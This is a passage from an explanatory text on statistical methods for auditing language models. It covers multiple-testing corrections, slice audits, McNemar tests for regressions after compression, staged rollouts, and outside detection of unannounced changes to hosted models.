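The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With ten slices, a slice needs a p-value below 0.005 instead of 0.05. This keeps the chance of even one false finding below 5%, but it also misses more real ones. Holm's method gives the same protection and misses slightly fewer real findings.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It limits the expected share of false findings among everything reported, known as the false discovery rate. The evaluator sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest rank r for which

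p₍ᵣ₎ ≤ q × r / L

where L is the number of slices tested and q is the limit, say 10%. Every slice up to that rank counts as a finding. Suppose ten slices have p-values of 0.002, 0.011, 0.028 and 0.045, and six above 0.10. The thresholds are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and so on, so the procedure selects three slices. Bonferroni would select one, and an evaluator who made no correction would report four.

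*Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, states that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is valid when tests are independent or positively related. Mutually exclusive slices may not meet this condition, because for a fixed number of failures, more in one slice means fewer in the rest. The stricter Benjamini–Yekutieli version is valid under any dependence. The review also warns that correction does not remove the winner's curse, so the size of a selected effect still needs checking on new data.

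With either method, the evaluator has to count every slice tested, including the unremarkable ones. That is difficult when no one knows in advance how many slices a search program will try. Slice Finder therefore uses *alpha-investing*, which starts with an allowance for false alarms, uses some of it on each test and restores some with each finding.

Corrections for multiple comparisons can be very cautious on small tests. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) simulated evaluations with right-or-wrong grades and between 15 and 1,000 items. The chance of any false finding averaged 2.3% with Holm's method and 2.5% with Benjamini–Hochberg, about half the usual 5% limit. Their average power to identify the best option was only 22% and 26%, respectively.

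### JANUS, an audit with decoys

Repantis and colleagues propose a procedure called JANUS for deciding which error patterns to report:

1. Write down a fixed list of yes/no properties, such as "the input is long", before looking at the errors. If past errors suggested a property, they must come from items outside the audit.
2. Split the items into a discovery set and a holdout set.
3. In the discovery set, subtract the error rate of items without each property from that of items with it.
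4. Make decoys by picking properties at random and shuffling their yes/no labels among the items. A decoy has as many "yes" items as the real property, but only a chance relation to the errors.
5. For each possible threshold, count the real properties (R) and the decoys (D) with a difference at least that large in either direction. With L real properties and K decoys, the estimated share of false findings is (L/K) × D / R. Choose the lowest threshold at which this share is at most 10%.
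6. Recalculate the differences for the selected properties in the holdout set. Report a property only if the difference has the same direction, is at least 10 percentage points, and is based on enough items in both groups.

For example, suppose six of ten real properties and eight of 200 decoys reach a threshold of 25 points. Since 4% of the decoys reach it by chance, about 10 × 0.04 = 0.4 real properties should too. The estimated share of false findings among the six is 0.4/6, or about 7%, so all six go on to the holdout set.

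Repantis and colleagues first tested JANUS on a weakness they had introduced deliberately. They gave 160 questions to Claude Haiku 4.5, each asking for a renewal code in a document full of tables. In half the questions, one table linked the project directly to its code. In the others, the model had to look up the project's vendor, then the vendor's subsidiary, then the subsidiary's code. It got 65% of these multi-step questions wrong, compared with 7.5% of the direct ones. In several errors, it gave the vendor's or subsidiary's identifier instead of the code, as if it had stopped partway.

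JANUS confirmed six properties, five of which were versions of the same problem, such as long chains combined with indirect questions. The model also made fewer errors when the relevant rows came late in their tables. Even the largest effect shrank, from 67 points in the discovery set to 48 in the holdout set. Across 200 different splits of the same answers, the long-chain property passed every time, but three of the other five passed only 132 to 144 times.

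The next tests used two public benchmarks. The model got 66 of 150 questions wrong on MuSiQue, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs, and 59 of 115 wrong on part of LongBench v2. JANUS confirmed none of the seven properties tested on MuSiQue or the 41 tested on LongBench v2. SliceLine, which searched a different set of combinations, found groups with error rates of up to 57% on MuSiQue and 93% on LongBench v2. Those groups could be real weaknesses, but a high error rate in the same data SliceLine searched is not enough to establish that.

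To measure false reports, the researchers shuffled the errors among the items 50,000 times, so that any pattern left was due to chance. They ran JANUS and Benjamini–Hochberg with the same holdout check. The table gives the share of shuffled audits with at least one confirmed pattern.

| Audit | JANUS | Benjamini–Hochberg |
|---|---|---|
| Table lookups | 3.3% | 1.4% |
| MuSiQue | 2.6% | 1.6% |
| LongBench v2 | 8.5% | 1.4% |

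The 8.5% rate of false reports is partly due to having too few decoys. If all the differences are independent and equally variable, the largest chance difference among 41 real properties will exceed the largest among 100 decoys about 29% of the time. When that happens, no decoy reaches the real property's value, so the estimated share of false findings is zero. The holdout check removes many of these cases. With 1,000 decoys, the rate of false reports on LongBench v2 fell to 3.7%.

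On the real answers, Benjamini–Hochberg with a 10% limit on the false discovery rate confirmed the same six patterns in the table questions and none in the benchmarks. Repantis and colleagues do not claim that JANUS is better. For a fixed list of yes/no properties, their results favour the standard correction with a holdout check.

### How large a difference an audit can find

Other simulated audits included one real pattern, in which errors occurred on 40% of items without a certain property and more often on items with it.

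| Simulated audit | Discovery and holdout items | Confirmed, 5-point gap | Confirmed, 10-point gap | Confirmed, 15-point gap | Gap needed for about 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table lookups | 80 and 80 | 0.9% | 3.3% | 8.7% | 36 to 37 points |
| MuSiQue | 75 and 75 | 1.0% | 3.7% | 9.7% | 36 to 37 points |
| LongBench v2 | 55 and 60 | 0.4% | 1.5% | 3.8% | 46 to 47 points |

With 80 discovery and 80 holdout items, JANUS would miss a real 10-point gap about 29 times in 30. A gap that size is large in practice, since it could mean that a system fails on 50% of one kind of request and 40% of the others. The audit of table questions succeeded because its main gap was 57.5 points.

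Power is low partly because, with 40 items in each group, the standard error of the difference is about 11 points, which is larger than the gap itself. The holdout rule also lowers power. If the true gap is exactly 10 points, the observed gap will fall below the 10-point minimum about half the time, however many items the evaluator collects. An evaluator who cares about 10-point gaps should therefore set a lower minimum, say 3 points, and collect enough items to measure it.

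Small slices are harder to find than those in the simulation, where every property applied to about half the items. Repantis and colleagues give a formula for the number of holdout items needed. For a true gap of 20 points, from 40% to 60%, passing the 10-point holdout check 80% of the time takes about 68 items if half of them are in the slice, about 360 if 5% are, and about 1,700 if 1% are. These figures leave out the discovery stage, and the approximation is rough when the slice has so few items.

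Oversampling rare slices reduces the total number of items an evaluator needs to test. Suppose an evaluator tests 40 slices with a Bonferroni correction, and the system fails on 20% of requests in one slice and 10% of requests elsewhere. The evaluator needs about 170 items from that slice to detect the higher failure rate with 80% power. If the slice makes up 1% of traffic, a random sample would need about 17,000 items to include that many from it.

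Low power also makes a report of "no difference" hard to interpret. For the table questions, JANUS missed a real 10-point gap 96.7% of the time and reported nothing in 96.7% of the shuffled audits with no real pattern. An empty report is almost equally likely with or without such a gap, so it gives almost no evidence either way. A confidence interval for the difference is more informative. If both halves of a 160-item test have a 40% error rate, the 95% interval runs from about −15 to +15 points, so a gap of 20 points is unlikely but a gap of 10 is still possible.

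### Reporting results by slice

The evaluator should choose and define the main slices before seeing any grades, then report results for all of them, including those with no apparent problem, with item counts and uncertainty intervals. If the evaluator singles out some slices as worse than the rest, they should correct for the number of slices tested.

A slice found by searching needs to be tested on new requests. The evaluator defines the slice using only properties of the request, randomly samples new requests that match the definition from the logs, and grades them without changing the definition. The evaluator then reports the failure rate on these new requests. When new requests are scarce, splitting the original data in two and measuring the rate on one half is a reasonable substitute, but only if the search used just the other half.

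Suppose the document assistant from the earlier sampling example failed on 4 of 20 ordinary requests to compare two documents. The evaluator noticed this pattern while reading the errors, so the 20% failure rate is probably too high. On 200 new requests of the same kind, the assistant failed 12 times, a rate of 6%.

| Slice | How chosen | Items | Failures | Failure rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
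| Ordinary requests | In advance | 400 | 8 | 2% | 1% to 4% |
| Long documents | In advance | 300 | 30 | 10% | 7% to 14% |
| Low-resource language | In advance | 300 | 90 | 30% | 25% to 35% |
| Comparing two documents | Found in errors, retested | 200 | 12 | 6% | 3% to 10% |

The new slice still fails about three times as often as ordinary requests, which may be reason enough to fix it. It overlaps with the ordinary slice, so its 200 extra items should not be counted as a separate group in the overall rate. If the evaluator had also retested five other suspected slices and found nothing, the report would need to include those results so that readers could tell how many slices the evaluator tried before finding this one.

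## Testing a changed system against its baseline

A slice with a 30% failure rate may have had that rate since launch. To find out whether a change raised it, an evaluator runs the old version (the baseline) and the new one on the same items and compares the results item by item.

Testing both versions on the same items removes the noise that comes from comparing two different samples. On most items, both versions are right or both are wrong, so the evaluator learns about the change from the *flips*, the items that one version gets right and the other gets wrong. The evaluator should rerun the baseline instead of reusing old scores, and keep the hardware, settings and grading the same, so that the change under test is the only difference.

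### From flips to a p-value

Each of the N items falls into one of four groups:

| | Baseline right | Baseline wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **New version right** | d | c |
| **New version wrong** | b | a |

Of N test items, only the baseline gets b right, only the new version gets c right, and both get d right. The baseline's accuracy is (b + d)/N and the new version's is (c + d)/N, so the loss in accuracy is (b − c)/N. The items on which the versions agree cancel out.

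Quinn McNemar published a test based on this fact in 1947, and Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, adapt it to changed language models. If the two versions are equally accurate, a flip is as likely to go one way as the other, like a fair coin toss. With n = b + c flips, the p-value is the chance of getting at least b heads in n tosses:

p = [C(n, b) + C(n, b + 1) + … + C(n, n)] / 2ⁿ

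where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If nine of ten flips are newly wrong, p = (10 + 1)/1,024, or about 0.01. This is the *exact one-sided McNemar test*. It is exact because it needs no approximation, and one-sided because it looks only for losses.

Suppose that on 1,000 items the new version gets 60 newly wrong and 40 newly right, a net loss of 2 points. If each of those 100 items had been equally likely to change in either direction, the chance of at least 60 becoming wrong would be about 0.03. An evaluator who knew only the two scores, both near 50%, and treated them as independent would calculate a standard error of √(2 × 0.25/1,000), or 2.2 points, for the difference, and a p-value of about 0.19. If both scores were near 90%, the independent calculation would give a p-value of about 0.07, so pairing the results by item helps less in that case.

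The number of items needed depends on the share of items that flip, f, as well as on the loss, δ. For 80% power at the 0.05 threshold, it is approximately

N = 6.2 × f / δ²

Detecting a loss of 0.4 points with a paired test takes about 19,000 items if 5% of them flip, meaning their results differ between the baseline and the changed system. Two separate samples would need far more items. If 10% flip, the paired test needs twice as many items, because more of the flips are noise.

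In a small slice, the number of flips also limits how small the p-value can be. Four newly wrong items and none newly right give p = 1/16, so a slice with fewer than five flips cannot reach the 0.05 threshold. With a Bonferroni correction for 20 slices, the minimum is nine flips, all newly wrong.

The coin-toss argument assumes independent items, so an evaluator cannot count repeated runs of one question separately. Kübler and colleagues average such runs into one score per question, then randomly swap the two versions' scores within questions many times to see how large a difference chance produces. They used this method on gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI reasoning model, with 24 runs per question. Reducing its context limit from 128,000 to 32,000 tokens cut accuracy from 65.6% to 58.6%, a loss far too large to be chance. A mistaken setting in a harness could have the same effect without triggering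 an error message.

### Flips when nothing should have changed

Kübler and colleagues first tested changes that in theory lose nothing. They ran Llama-3.1 8B on 25,282 items from six benchmarks at temperature zero, then repeated the run unchanged. They also tried different serving software, one graphics processor instead of eight, and an older type of processor. Between 1.3% and 2.8% of the items flipped. The flips were nearly balanced, with p-values from 0.56 to 0.92 for all items pooled.

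These flips come from rounding. At limited precision, adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different sum. In the 16-bit format bf16, (256 + 1) + 1 gives 256, because bf16 cannot represent 257 and rounds it down to 256 after each addition, while 256 + (1 + 1) gives 258. The order of additions can depend on the hardware, the software and which other requests are in the same batch. The differences are tiny, but they can reverse the ranking of two tokens whose probabilities are almost equal, and everything the model writes afterwards may then differ.

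Near-ties are common. In *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, Almeida Felicio (2026) found that 16-bit rounding left the top two tokens exactly tied at a median of 1.16% of steps. If ties were independent at that rate, about 90% of 200-token replies would contain at least one. Longer replies therefore have more chances to diverge. In the plain rerun of Llama, 328 of the 331 flips were in MATH, a set of hard math problems, and four of the six benchmarks had none.

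Models that reason at length may vary more. Kübler and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Yuan and colleagues, which found that the accuracy of such models differed by up to 9% between setups that should have been equivalent. An evaluator can measure this variation by running the baseline twice, then report the flips between those two runs next to the flips between the baseline and the new version.

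### Small losses and one very large one

Kübler and colleagues then tested changes that could lose accuracy. One was to store the model's key-value cache, its saved calculations for earlier tokens, in 8 bits instead of 16. On Llama-3.1 8B, 1,241 items went from right to wrong and 1,042 from wrong to right. Accuracy fell by 0.79 points, with a p-value of 0.000017. Treating the scores as independent would have given a p-value of about 0.04.

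The same change to Llama-3.3 70B lowered its score by 0.29 points on 20,282 items (p = 0.025). Kübler and colleagues tested 13 lossy versions of various models, and this result would not remain significant after correcting for 13 comparisons. Their claim that they can confidently attribute losses of this size to real degradation is therefore too strong.

The 70B model's score fell from 57% to 18% when it was compressed to 4 bits, a drop large enough to notice without a statistical test. The size of the drop was also a clue to its cause. The same compressed model lost much less when the researchers spot-checked it in different serving software, which pointed to a bug in the original software.

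When the test finds no significant loss, a confidence interval is again more informative than the p-value. For one 8-bit version of the 8B model, the estimate was a gain of 0.04 points, with a 95% interval from a loss of about 0.3 points to a gain of about 0.4. A team that had decided beforehand to accept losses of up to half a point could release that version, at least for traffic that resembles the benchmarks.

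### Finding a loss confined to one slice

A set of tests can show a loss because every slice gets slightly worse or because one gets much worse. Kübler and colleagues compare three ways of combining results from several benchmarks, which work equally well for slices:

- The *pooled test* adds up the flips from all slices and runs one McNemar test.
- The *largest-drop test* calculates (b − c)/√(b + c) for each slice and takes the highest value. It then replaces every flip with a coin toss, thousands of times, to see how often chance produces a value that high.
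- *Fisher's method* runs a McNemar test in each slice, adds up the logarithms of the p-values, and compares −2 times that sum with a chi-squared distribution.

Suppose five slices each have 50 newly wrong answers and 50 newly right ones, and a sixth has 30 newly wrong and ten newly right. The pooled test gives p = 0.21, because the 500 balanced flips add noise that hides the imbalance in the other 40. Fisher's method gives 0.07, and the largest-drop test gives about 0.006. In simulations by Kübler and colleagues, the largest-drop test was also the best at detecting a drop in one task, while the pooled test was best when all tasks dropped slightly.

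Their results on real models include both patterns.

| Change | Loss in points | Pooled | Largest drop | Fisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, plain rerun | −0.02 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| 8B, 8-bit weights | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.014 | 0.013 |
| 8B, compressed cache | 0.79 | 0.00002 | 0.0009 | 0.0004 |
| 70B, compressed cache | 0.29 | 0.025 | 0.046 | 0.076 |

With 8-bit weights, the strongest sign of a loss was on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, where 17 items flipped from right to wrong and only four from wrong to right. The pooled test did not detect this because only 21 of the 1,126 flips were on GPQA. The loss may still be due to chance, since a 4-bit version of the same model, which is more heavily compressed, lost only about half as much on GPQA. Testing on new questions of the same kind would help settle whether the loss is real.

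Kübler and colleagues suggest flagging a change if any of the three tests gives a p-value below 0.05. This could raise the false alarm rate to as much as 15%, although it was lower in their simulations. The largest-drop and Fisher results also depend on how the evaluator slices the data, which is another reason to fix the slices in advance.

### The dispute over flips and accuracy

Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, argued that accuracy is the wrong measure for compressed models. They compressed Llama 2 and Yi chat models in several ways and found that accuracy usually changed by no more than 2 points, while the share of flips (answers that changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right) reached 13.6%. Counting changes from one wrong answer to another would have added 20% to 40% to the flips on multiple-choice tests.

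Dutta and colleagues explain why so many flips nearly cancel, even though a right answer has more ways to become wrong than a wrong one has to become right. Compression changes wrong answers more often because models tend to have a smaller *top margin*, the gap in probability between their best and second-best options, when they are wrong. One 4-bit version of Llama 2 70B changed 5.0% of its right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. If the model had started with 600 right answers out of 1,000, it would change 30 right answers and 53 wrong ones. Typically, at least a third of those 53 would become right, offsetting 18 or more of the 30 losses.

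To find out whether flips matter to users, Dutta and colleagues had GPT-4 score replies to 80 two-turn questions. Llama 2 70B scored 7.43 out of 10 before compression and between 6.80 and 7.23 after it. However, two compressed versions of the 13B model scored about 0.3 points higher than the original, which the researchers attribute to noise in the grading. They also read the replies and describe clear mistakes, but they call this reading subjective. They say flips are only a warning and may not lead to visible harm.

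Kübler and colleagues reply that 2 points is an arbitrary limit for a negligible loss, and that flips also occur when a model has not got worse. Two compressed versions of Llama-3.1 8B had similar shares of flips, 8.7% and 9.0%, but the first showed no loss of accuracy while the second lost 0.79 points. A rule that rejects any version with more than 5% flips would have rejected both and accepted the 70B model with the compressed cache.

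Kübler and colleagues are right that a count of flips without their direction cannot show that a model got worse. But their test can only detect losses on the benchmarks it uses. A company whose software depends on the exact behaviour of the old version may care about 2,201 changed results even if they balance out, and a user whose request now gets a wrong answer does not benefit from someone else's improvement. It therefore makes sense to report newly wrong and newly right items separately, next to the flips from a rerun. According to *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), Blagojevich and Sunderland already report compression effects this way, as the flips beyond those caused by restarts and by changes of software or batch.

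Almeida Felicio measured changed behaviour without using correct answers. She compared 19 models with 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies. For each token, she calculated the *total variation*, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two versions' probabilities. It closely matched the share of steps at which the most probable token changed, with a median ratio of 1.05. A provider could calculate it on ungraded requests from a rare slice and use the results to choose which outputs to have graded. Total variation does not show whether the new tokens are worse, and Almeida Felicio says that a copy's closeness to the original does not always match its accuracy on tasks.

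### Dropping items that never flip

Since items on which both versions agree add nothing to the McNemar test, Kübler and colleagues recommend removing items that are unlikely to flip. They ran Llama-3.1 8B ten times on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, at a temperature of 0.3. The model got almost half of the items right every time or wrong every time. Without those items, the test would take about half as much computation and still contain 86% of the flips caused by 4-bit weights and 89% of those caused by the compressed cache.

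This works for compression because compression acts much like random noise and mostly changes answers that were already uncertain. But a bug can break something the model has always done reliably. Suppose a test includes 40 Welsh questions that the baseline gets right in all ten noisy runs, and a change to the harness corrupts accented letters, causing the model to get 15 of them wrong. If no answers flip the other way, the McNemar test on the Welsh slice gives p = 1/32,768. The trimmed test contains none of the 40 questions, so it cannot detect the bug.

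Trimming discarded 11% to 14% of the flips, so even compression changes some answers that had seemed stable. A trimmed set is a sensible way to compare many compression settings quickly, but the evaluator should run the full set, including the items the baseline always gets right, before a release and after any change to the harness or inference stack.

### Compression losses that the average hides

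Researchers noticed uneven losses before the current generation of language models. Dutta and colleagues cite studies from 2020 and 2021 by Hooker and others, in which compressed image classifiers kept their accuracy but became more biased. In Dutta and colleagues' own tests, scores fell more on the harder second turn of a conversation. Llama 2 70B lost up to 10% of its score on that turn, compared with about 5% over both turns.

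Kübler and colleagues (2026) also found that the effect of compression varies by task. The table shows the change in accuracy, in points, after compression to 4-bit weights.

| Benchmark | Items | Llama-3.1 8B | Mistral Small 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following precise instructions) | 541 | −3.9 | −5.5 |
| MATH | 5,000 | −4.0 | −1.5 |
| GPQA | 1,192 | −0.6 | −1.6 |
| MMLU-Pro | 12,032 | −1.5 | −0.6 |
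| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 5,761 | −0.4 | −0.5 |
| MuSR (reasoning about stories) | 756 | −0.4 | +0.4 |
| All items | 25,282 | −1.7 | −0.9 |

IFEval makes up only 2% of the items, so Mistral's 5.5-point loss there lowered its overall score by just 0.12 points. The loss is unlikely to be due to chance, since the McNemar test gives a p-value of about 0.002, which remains significant after correcting for six benchmarks, and Llama also lost far more on IFEval than on average. An operator whose customers need replies in a strict format could find the 4-bit model much worse than its overall score suggests.

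These six benchmarks do not compare languages. Almeida Felicio included some questions machine-translated into Portuguese, but only as a control, and she notes that studying language would require texts originally written in each one. A small loss in English is weak evidence of how large the loss is in Welsh, so an operator that compresses a multilingual model should run a separate paired test in each important language, with enough items to detect the smallest loss that would matter there.

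### Choosing which slices to retest

Running every item after every change can be expensive, especially for agents that take many steps. In *CASPER*, published in August 2026, researchers at the University of Ottawa and Huawei describe a way to test a few items from each slice and then rank the slices by how likely they are to have got worse:

1. Run every item on the old version and calculate ten measures of the agent's behaviour from its logs, such as the share of turns it spent testing its work.
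2. Use an evolutionary search, which repeatedly alters and recombines candidate groupings, to form slices in which the agent behaved similarly and mostly succeeded or mostly failed.
3. Train a model to predict success from the ten measures.
4. Run one to four items from each slice on the new version.
5. Use the change in failures among those items, and the share of the slice they represent, to classify the slice as worse, better or unchanged.
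6. Rank the slices classified as worse first, then the better ones, then the unchanged ones. Within each class, put the slices with the largest changes in predicted success first.

The researchers tested this on 500 software repair tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with two changes of model and two changes of prompt.

| Change | Tasks solved before | Tasks solved after | Slices that got worse |
|---|---|---|---|
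| Devstral Small 2 to Kimi K2 Thinking | 56.4% | 63.4% | 13 of 52 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.5 | 71.4% | 76.8% | 7 of 52 |
| New instructions for submitting work | 56.4% | 50.6% | 28 of 52 |
| Tool calls instead of commands in text | 37.8% | 62.4% | 12 of 60 |

Three of the four changes raised the overall score but made between 7 and 13 slices worse. The last change raised the score by almost 25 points, and few teams would look for a regression after a gain that large.

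However, each slice contains only five to 19 tasks, and the researchers counted any rise in failures as a regression. The search also favours slices in which every task had the same result on the old version, and a slice with no failures can only stay the same or get worse. If a slice had ten tasks that all passed on the old version, and each had a 5% chance of failing when the unchanged agent was rerun, the slice would appear to get worse 40% of the time. The researchers report no such rerun, so the number of real regressions is unknown.

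A ranking's score is the area under the curve of the share of regressed slices found against the share of slices inspected. CASPER scored between 7.7% and 49.5% higher than random order, the only ranking it was compared with, but these figures are for the best of 12 configurations, chosen after seeing the results. Testing more items per slice generally helped. In the Claude comparison with three tasks per slice, the worst configuration scored 0.37, below the 0.41 for random order.

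The savings are also moderate, since running four tasks from each of 52 slices takes 208 runs, or 42% of the full set. CASPER could help a team decide where to look first, but a low ranking doesn't mean that a slice has passed a test. The researchers have tried it only on software repair, and other uses would need different measures of behaviour.

### What a small canary group can detect

In a staged rollout, an operator first gives the new version to a small *canary* group, perhaps 1% of users, and expands the group if nothing goes wrong. This limits the harm from a bad release and tests the system on real hardware with real requests. But with so few users, only large or obvious faults show up quickly.

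Suppose a service receives 100,000 requests a day, and a 1% canary group sends about 1,000 of them. If the new version garbles 5% of its replies, the group will get about 50 garbled replies on the first day, and somebody will probably notice. A fault that affects one request in 10,000 has only a 10% chance of appearing that day. The test would have to run for 30 days with a 1% group, or three days with a 10% group, for the fault to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once.

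Quiet losses take longer to detect. In the earlier example, where accuracy falls from 90% to 50% on a slice with 1% of traffic, the canary group would receive about four extra bad answers a day. If users report one bad answer in 200, the operator would receive one extra complaint every 50 days. Detecting the overall loss with 80% power would take about 35,000 graded canary replies, or 35 days of the group's traffic, even if the operator knew the baseline's accuracy exactly. Grading only the damaged slice would take about 20 replies, or two days of the group's traffic.

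These figures assume independent requests, but operators usually assign whole users or conversations to one version. If 50 users sent 20 requests each, and results for the same user had a correlation of 0.2, the 1,000 requests would be about as informative as 208 independent ones.

The group also has to be exposed to the conditions that trigger the fault. A canary release on one kind of chip cannot reveal a bug that occurs only on another, and a 30-minute stage cannot reveal a bug that affects only sessions idle for an hour, like the one in Claude Code. Staff and volunteers may use the product differently from customers and may not write in its less common languages.

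A canary comparison loses the advantage of pairing because the two groups send different requests. *Shadow testing* restores pairing by sending a copy of each selected request to the new version. The user sees only the old version's reply, but the operator grades both. The operator can then use the McNemar test as before release, but on current traffic. Shadow testing doubles the computation for those requests, and the operator has to prevent the copy from triggering actions such as payments. It works best for single replies, because in a longer conversation the user's next message responds to the old version's answer.

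Before starting a rollout, the operator can decide how large a drop in each main slice would stop it, and keep the group small until each slice has enough graded replies. With a 1% group and a well-measured baseline, detecting a fall from 90% to 80% in a slice with 1% of traffic requires about 70 graded requests, or about a week of traffic. An operator who expanded to 10% of users after one day without visible problems would have only about ten requests from that slice to judge from.

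## Auditing hosted models from outside

Only the operator of a system can run a canary release or a shadow test. A company that rents a hosted model receives text and, from some providers, the probabilities of the most likely tokens. It can't inspect the weights and seldom gets a complete list of changes. Many providers offer endpoints (addresses for sending requests) that are supposed to keep serving one version of a model, but the customer has to trust that the version name is accurate.

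### Change detection as a hypothesis test

*Change detection* tests whether a served model's output distribution has altered, for better or worse. Write P(y | x) for the probability that the model gave reply y to prompt x at an earlier date, and Q(y | x) for the probability now, with the same settings. The two hypotheses are

H₀: P(y | x) = Q(y | x) for every prompt x and reply y

H₁: P(y | x) ≠ Q(y | x) for at least one prompt and reply

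The customer sends the same prompts on both dates, measures how far apart the two sets of replies are, and calculates how often chance alone would produce a distance that large. Rejecting H₀ is evidence that the outputs have shifted on those prompts, but failing to reject it provides little evidence about prompts the customer did not send. The test does not measure whether answers are correct, so it can reject H₀ after a fault is repaired as well as after one is introduced.

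### The 2023 study of ChatGPT

The best-known early comparison is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which tested the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on the same tasks. The arithmetic test initially used 500 prime numbers. The March version of GPT-4 correctly called 97.6% of them prime and the June version 2.4%, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

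Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, pointed out that a model could get a perfect score on this test by always answering "prime", because every number in it was prime. When they tested GPT-4 on 500 composite numbers, the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite". They concluded that both versions were equally bad at the task.

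In a revision that October, Chen and colleagues tested the models on 500 primes and 500 composites. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. Their breakdown of the answers implies that the March version of GPT-4 got about 70% of the composites right. This seems to contradict the critics, but Chen and colleagues used easier composites. They drew theirs at random from the composites between 1,000 and 20,000, more than half of which are even, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor used only products of two primes above 30.

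The format of GPT-4's replies changed more clearly than its ability did. The prompt asked the model to think step by step, but the average reply shrank from 638 characters in March to 4 in June. Without that instruction, accuracy was 59.6% in March and 51.0% in June, so most of the March version's lead came from writing out its reasoning.

Format also affected the programming test. The share of GPT-4's answers that ran directly fell from 52% to 10% on 50 problems. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that the newer version added text around its code, and that the study did not check whether the code itself was correct. GPT-4 improved from 1.2% to 37.8% on another task, which required combining facts from several sources.

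Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a model's capability, which is what it can do with a suitable prompt, from its behaviour, which is what it does with a particular prompt. They found no evidence of lost capability but agreed that changed behaviour can break a product built on the model. For example, a program that executes replies as code will fail if the replies start to include commentary. The study they reviewed compared two versions that OpenAI had labelled as different, so it did not test whether an endpoint with a fixed name had changed.

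### One letter, one token, every hour

Checking for unannounced changes requires repeated tests, which become expensive if each one is a full benchmark. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, greatly reduced the cost by using token probabilities. Compression and further training usually alter most of a model's weights, so they should slightly change the probabilities of the next token after almost any prompt. The researchers therefore use the prompt "x":

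1. Send "x" and request one output token, together with the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens. A log-probability is the natural logarithm of a probability. Providers return between 5 and 20 of them.
2. Repeat the request to collect a sample from each of two periods. Rounding on the provider's hardware makes the numbers vary even when nothing has changed.
3. List every token that appears in any reply. If a token is missing from one reply, give it the lowest log-probability in that reply.
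4. Average each token's log-probability within each period, and take the mean absolute difference between the two periods:

   S = (|a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + … + |aₘ − bₘ|) / m

   where aᵢ and bᵢ are the two averages for token i, and m is the number of tokens.
5. Pool the replies, divide them at random into two groups many times, and recalculate S each time. The p-value is the share of random divisions with an S at least as large as the real one.

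For example, if three tokens average −0.2, −2.0 and −4.0 in the first period and −0.4, −1.5 and −3.8 in the second, S is (0.2 + 0.5 + 0.2)/3, or 0.3.

To measure accuracy, the researchers made 290 altered copies of five small open-weight models by training them further, removing weights or adding noise. They compared their method with two others. One uses 100 multiple-choice algebra questions from MMLU. The other, model equality testing, compares 50-token replies to 25 prompts. The AUC in the table measures how well each method separates altered models from unaltered ones.

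| Method | AUC (95% interval) | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 (0.864 to 0.958) | $0.14 |
| MMLU algebra questions | 0.878 (0.802 to 0.944) | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 (0.612 to 0.731) | $146 |

The methods differ far more in cost than in accuracy, and the intervals for the first two overlap. The costs assume GPT-4.1 prices and one reply to each prompt per hour. The accuracy figures come from tests with ten replies from each version, so at that rate the customer would need about ten hours of replies after a change to match them.

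Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months, counting each combination of provider and model as one endpoint.

| Provider | Suspected changes | Endpoints | Endpoint-years observed | Changes per endpoint-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 9 | 14 | 4.1 | 2.2 |
| Lambda | 6 | 18 | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| Azure | 2 | 4 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Crusoe | 1 | 4 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
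| Nebius | 7 | 36 | 8.2 | 0.9 |
| Chutes | 11 | 71 | 13.0 | 0.8 |
| xAI | 1 | 14 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| OpenAI | 0 | 19 | 6.9 | 0 |
| Hyperbolic | 0 | 8 | 1.8 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| All | 37 | 189 | 42.8 | 0.86 |

Most of these counts are too small to rank the providers. OpenAI showed no changes in 6.9 endpoint-years, but by the rule of three its true rate could still be as high as about 0.4 changes per endpoint per year. Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected open-weight models, which customers might have expected to stay the same because their weights are public.

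The survey used a much stricter rule than the laboratory test because testing every hour at the 0.05 threshold would produce about 440 false alarms per endpoint per year. It compared adjacent windows of 24 replies and reported a change only if S exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An S of 1.0 means that the listed tokens' probabilities changed by a factor of about 2.7 on average. The survey therefore probably missed many small changes, including some that the method could detect in the laboratory.

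No provider confirmed any of the changes. Lambda and Nebius replied that they could not share details, and xAI and Fireworks did not reply. On one Chutes endpoint, the decoded tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same. The researchers think this was a superficial change to the tokenizer.

The method also depends on providers' cooperation. Only 164 of the 710 endpoints that responded on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log-probabilities. In September 2025 OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens for GPT-4.1 models accessed through OpenRouter, which blocks the one-token request there. A provider could also recognise the probe and return stored probabilities.

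### Detection from text alone

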